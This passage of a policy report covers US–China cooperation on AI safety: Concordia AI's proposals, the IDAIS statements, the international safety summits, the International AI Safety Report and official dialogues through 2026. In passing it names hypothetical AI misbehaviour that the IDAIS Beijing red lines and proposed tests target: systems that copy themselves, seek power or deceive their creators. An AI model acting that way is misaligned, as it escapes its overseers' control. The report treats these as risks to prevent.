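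Last, they proposed sharing the benefits of AI with the Global South, where they thought China could contribute particularly strongly. Developers could, for instance, work with local communities so that new language models cover their languages. They also wrote that the spread of frontier models has "major dangers", so they asked for sharing "in safe and appropriate ways". One way is to let people use a model over the internet without giving them the model itself.

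China's export proposals of October 2026 draw a similar line. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies and applies to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to access through programming interfaces. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. China's commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Even if that is so, the draft would give Chinese researchers one more reason to check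 with a lawyer before sharing anything technical with foreigners. Ng has not commented publicly on it.

### What cooperation would give away

Ng's own suggestions in Sixth Tone were narrower than those in the joint article. She said dialogues between Chinese and American developers and safety experts could aim for agreement on technical matters "such as watermarking standards for generative AI". Watermarks are hidden signals that let software recognise text or images as AI-made. She also wanted the two sides to learn from each other about red-teaming and audits by outsiders.

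Whether it is safe to work on such things with a rival depends on what the rival would learn. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that cooperating is easier on ways to verify claims about AI systems and on written protocols for good practice than on shared infrastructure or model evaluations. The following is a rough application of their analysis to Ng's proposals, which they didn't assess themselves.

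| Proposal | Closest area | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking standards | Verification | Little |
| Outside audits | Verification | Little if auditors only confirm what a company has already claimed; more if they inspect data centres |
| Safety standards and conditions for a pause | Protocols | Little, unless they go into detail about national security |
| Exchange on licensing and incident reports | Protocols | Little |
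| Outside red-teaming | Evaluation | Little from general methods; a lot from tests for cyber or biological weapons |
| Joint alignment research | None of the four | Possibly how to build more capable models |

Most of the proposals that would reveal the fewest technical secrets would also do little about the gravest dangers. A watermark helps people spot a fake video, but it won't stop a terrorist from using a model to design a virus. The main exception is setting conditions for a pause, which could matter enormously and would reveal few secrets, though checking that a rival obeys them could reveal more.

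Red-teaming is one of the areas where cooperation is harder. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which helps in tests and is now built into some developers' products. A test of whether a model could attack a power grid might also require detailed knowledge of the grid. Wong's proposal for a joint committee to maintain tests for power-seeking and other hazardous behaviour would face some of the same problems.

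The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because an accidental war would have been a disaster for both. Bucknall and colleagues note that these devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Watermarking and incident reporting are somewhat similar, but alignment research is often harder to share safely, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to whoever is giving them.

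Companies also have secrets to protect. Jeff Ding told Sixth Tone that people in industry may worry that when they discuss safety, "they're revealing something related to their own company's AI capabilities as well". The same worry applies as much between two American companies as between an American and a Chinese one. Outside auditors could help if they saw the confidential details and published only whether a company's claims were true. Ng recommended audits in the same article, but as a practice to learn about, and she has not publicly answered Ding's objection.

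Ng seems to have doubted that companies could do without outside oversight. Sixth Tone paraphrased her as saying that the effectiveness of industry-led initiatives remained to be seen, especially after the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. If companies can't be relied on to govern themselves, someone else has to check their work. Both the US and Chinese governments would have to allow that outsider access to their countries' best models, and Ng hasn't said who it could be.

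## Summits and unofficial dialogues

In The Diplomat, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that the coming AI safety summits, the UN's Summit of the Future and the new official talks between China and the United States should build consensus on measures against frontier risks. Academics, companies and policymakers could compare domestic rules in less formal exchanges. This division makes sense because only governments can commit a country to action, so a scientist at an unofficial meeting can propose a limit on AI development without binding anyone to it.

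Ng told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that Chinese and foreign scientists already seemed to have "a level of agreement" on the importance of addressing the risks of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, so she called concrete action the most important next step. The agreement has since spread to heads of state, but much less action has followed.

### Who takes part in unofficial talks

Concordia AI keeps a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. In the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of them about frontier safety and governance. China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues across all subjects. The comparison is rough because the eight include talks with other Western countries, but frontier AI was clearly a very small part of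 what the two sides discussed.

Zhou, Ng and Tse found that the participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. This matters for the kind of agreement Ng wants, because retired diplomats can agree that AI must not help anyone make a virus, but they probably can't say how to test a model for that ability, and they have no influence over what a company does before a release.

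The count is now more than two years old, and other dialogues have taken place since. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue hosted four between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). They were about AI's effect on international security, so they would raise the total of eight but might not add to the two on frontier safety.

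### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

One of those two was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao founded it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Participants meet for a few days and then sign a joint statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the London meeting, and on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* for the details of the first statement.

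| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a certain capability; outside audits; a third of AI research budgets for safety and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
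| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; research on how to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement was mostly about what to prohibit, while the Venice and Shanghai statements dealt more with how to verify compliance. The London declaration was narrower and more urgent. Its signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now. They chose the kind of danger on which the two governments' interests overlap most.

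IDAIS also included some of the people Zhou, Ng and Tse had found missing. The head of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement, as did ByteDance's head of research in a personal capacity. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and Tse signed the Shanghai one. Ng is not listed as a signatory of any of the first four statements. She and her co-authors cited the dialogue as evidence that influential Chinese and Western experts agree on measures for frontier safety.

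It is much harder to show that IDAIS changed what any government does. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to IDAIS, "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers naturally want to report a success, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) provides slightly better evidence. Experts at a Chinese national laboratory quoted warnings from the Venice meeting when explaining the AI Safety Governance Framework in a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees, so the scientists' arguments had at least reached people who work on Chinese standards.

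Premier Li Qiang spoke about red lines at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting. The scientists may still have influenced him, because the Ditchley Park statement had already called for red lines, but the timing doesn't prove that they did.

There is even less evidence of influence on the American side. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but their accounts of the first four dialogues don't name any serving American official. Even if the dialogues persuaded the Chinese government, they could do only half of what Ng wants without access to the American government.

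### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, stressed at the opening session of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that AI must remain under human control. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded that dialogue on AI safety between China and the West "can yield meaningful results".

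The declaration called for more dialogue and research but didn't require anyone to test a model or delay a release. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said China had signed the same text as everybody else, "which is a good start". The summit may have mattered more inside China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and among the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" there. Carnegie's analysts are outsiders, but their judgement fits Ng's observation that the Party's study materials mentioned the summits with approval.

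The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Ng was in the writing group, and the interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Concordia AI, Tse represented the organisation at the summit and spoke at the ministers' session. He called for the international community to define red lines, test continuously for signs that a model is near one, and agree in advance how to respond if a model crosses it. The response could include mandatory human oversight and further safety research until the developer had shown that the model was safe. Tse's proposal is more specific about what should trigger restraint than anything Ng has said publicly.

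Tse also asked for the report's discussion of dangerous science to cover chemistry as well as biology. The full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), has a section on biological and chemical attacks. This may have been planned anyway, but it is rare to find a summit request followed by a matching change a few months later.

China took part in Seoul but did not join the 27 countries and the European Union that signed the ministers' statement there. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. China also sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special representative, a far more senior figure than Wu. As Concordia AI pointed out, the Paris statement mainly promoted AI development, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. The statement was therefore easier for China to sign than one about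 frontier risks would have been, and China's signature and choice of representative do not necessarily show that it had become more serious about AI safety than the United States.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Bengio shared a panel in Paris that went rather badly. According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, she thanked him for his report, called it "very, very long" and said she hadn't finished it. She argued that open-source models can be easier to regulate. Bengio replied that they are also easier to exploit, though he accepted that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Fu blamed tension between China and the United States for the lack of cooperation on risks.

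The two of them had signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice the year before, and they signed another in Shanghai five months later. This suggests that people who know each other from a long-running dialogue can disagree in public and keep working together. But the joint statements had not resolved their disagreement about how to treat open models, which was one of the questions that Zhou, Ng and Tse wanted governments to settle.

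The focus of the summits had changed considerably by the New Delhi meeting in February 2026. India called it the AI Impact Summit, and its technology minister wrote that for the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and access to computing power. China has pressed for developing countries to have a larger say since Bletchley, so this change suited it. China also had a small part in the safety report that the British government expected to be showcased in New Delhi, because it had nominated one of the report's expert advisers.

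### What Chinese and Western experts wrote together

The international report is the most lasting product of the summits, and Ng was in the writing group for all three versions. No version identifies the passages she wrote. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps explain why rival governments could support it.

That support has weakened. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel for the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). He stayed on the panel for the full report in January 2025, alongside Saif Khan from the US Commerce Department. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China but not the United States among its nominating countries. A newsletter post, *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), described this as the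 United States walking away from global AI safety.

That fairly describes the US government, which did not back the report's 2026 edition, but American experts and companies stayed involved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The Chinese government backed the report, but no major Chinese developer reviewed this edition, although Zhipu had reviewed the previous one.

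The Singapore meetings did better at bringing in companies from both countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025) lists Ng among the conference participants who contributed. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference on 26 April 2025. A planning committee wrote a draft, participants commented on it, and the writers kept the points that had broad agreement. They looked for research that competitors would want to share, and compared this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety.

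The second edition, which Ng helped coordinate, had contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This was much closer to the conversation between leading developers and safety experts that Ng had hoped for in Sixth Tone. She had expected the official US–China dialogue to create the opening for that conversation, but the experts kept meeting after the official talks had stopped.

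### China's preference for the United Nations

Concordia AI warned in a 2023 survey that successful cooperation would depend on choosing the right forum, because China clearly prefers to discuss AI under the United Nations. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported UN discussions on a new international institution for AI. The UN suits China's interests because every country has a seat there, whereas the host of a summit decides whom to invite, and because China presents itself at the UN as a champion of developing countries.

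For a while the United States was also willing to work at the UN. It proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was co-sponsored by China and more than 120 other countries and adopted unanimously in March 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse noted that the resolution covered testing, reports of misuse by third parties and the sharing of information about risks. In the summer of 2026, Brookings recounts, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But by then the United States had rejected centralised global governance of AI.

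Each power therefore has doubts about the other's preferred forums. China has been more flexible in practice. It attended the Bletchley and Paris summits, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported that China had opened a formal AI dialogue with Britain. The UN is a good place to discuss poorer countries' access to AI, which is one of Ng's concerns. It is less promising for setting technical limits on frontier models, because nearly 200 governments would have to agree on rules that affect a handful of companies in two countries.

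### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

Zhou, Ng and Tse saw hints that frontier safety would be on the agenda at the first round of the official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had said the talks would cover "risks and safety concerns around advanced AI". According to the governments' accounts, the Americans also raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

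In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was worthwhile, though neither country was likely to disagree with it publicly. The dialogue did not continue, and *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) described a "two-year halt" in official engagement on AI safety. The "window of opportunity" that Ng and her co-authors saw in early 2024 had closed within months, at least for officials.

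The United States and China agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, but on 10 September Thorbecke was still waiting for it to start. Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The incident channel could be the more useful of the two. If an AI agent running on a Chinese open-weight model shut down a group of American hospitals, Washington would need to find out quickly whether Beijing had ordered the attack, a criminal had, or nobody had. A phone call could prevent a dangerous mistake without requiring either side to reveal how its models work. But officials would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, and each side would have to believe what the other told it.

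Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Thorbecke's December column, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

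These accounts are compatible, but they describe different commitments. Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because it would cover every military use of AI. But without a text, neither government can hold the other to it, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on. Six months after Trump had spoken of possible guardrails, the two leaders agreed that some were needed but still hadn't specified which ones.

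Chinese scholars at Tsinghua CISS suggested that the renewed dialogue base its agenda on categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. This is one of the clearest signs that the report, which Ng helped write, has been useful to people who think about official talks. However, the report's first category is malicious use in general, and the report discusses cyber operations by groups associated with states, which the Tsinghua version leaves out. Omitting them would make the talks easier to start, but would also let both governments avoid discussing their own hackers.

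### From agreement to action

In April 2024, before the Geneva talks, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental body set up under a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. People from Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent worked on or reviewed them, as did people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US government's standards institute. One standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", when an AI application has more freedom to act than it should. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported that Ant Group employees had written most of the other standard. This work is close to the technical cooperation Ng recommended, but the academy can't make developers use its tests.

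The second Singapore report has the same limitation. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it. It draws on what leading developers already do and compares rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. A company could apply much of it immediately, but Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

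The main difficulty with Ng's next step is that the remaining work belongs to governments. In January 2024 it was reasonable to hope that agreement among scientists would lead fairly directly to action. Scientists have since done most of what anyone could ask of them by proposing red lines, ranking the research problems and writing down good practice. Governments would now have to make their own companies follow these practices and, in the hardest case, stop one of them from releasing a model that had failed a test. An unofficial dialogue can help to design that test, but it can't give a government a reason to accept the result when its own company is ahead.
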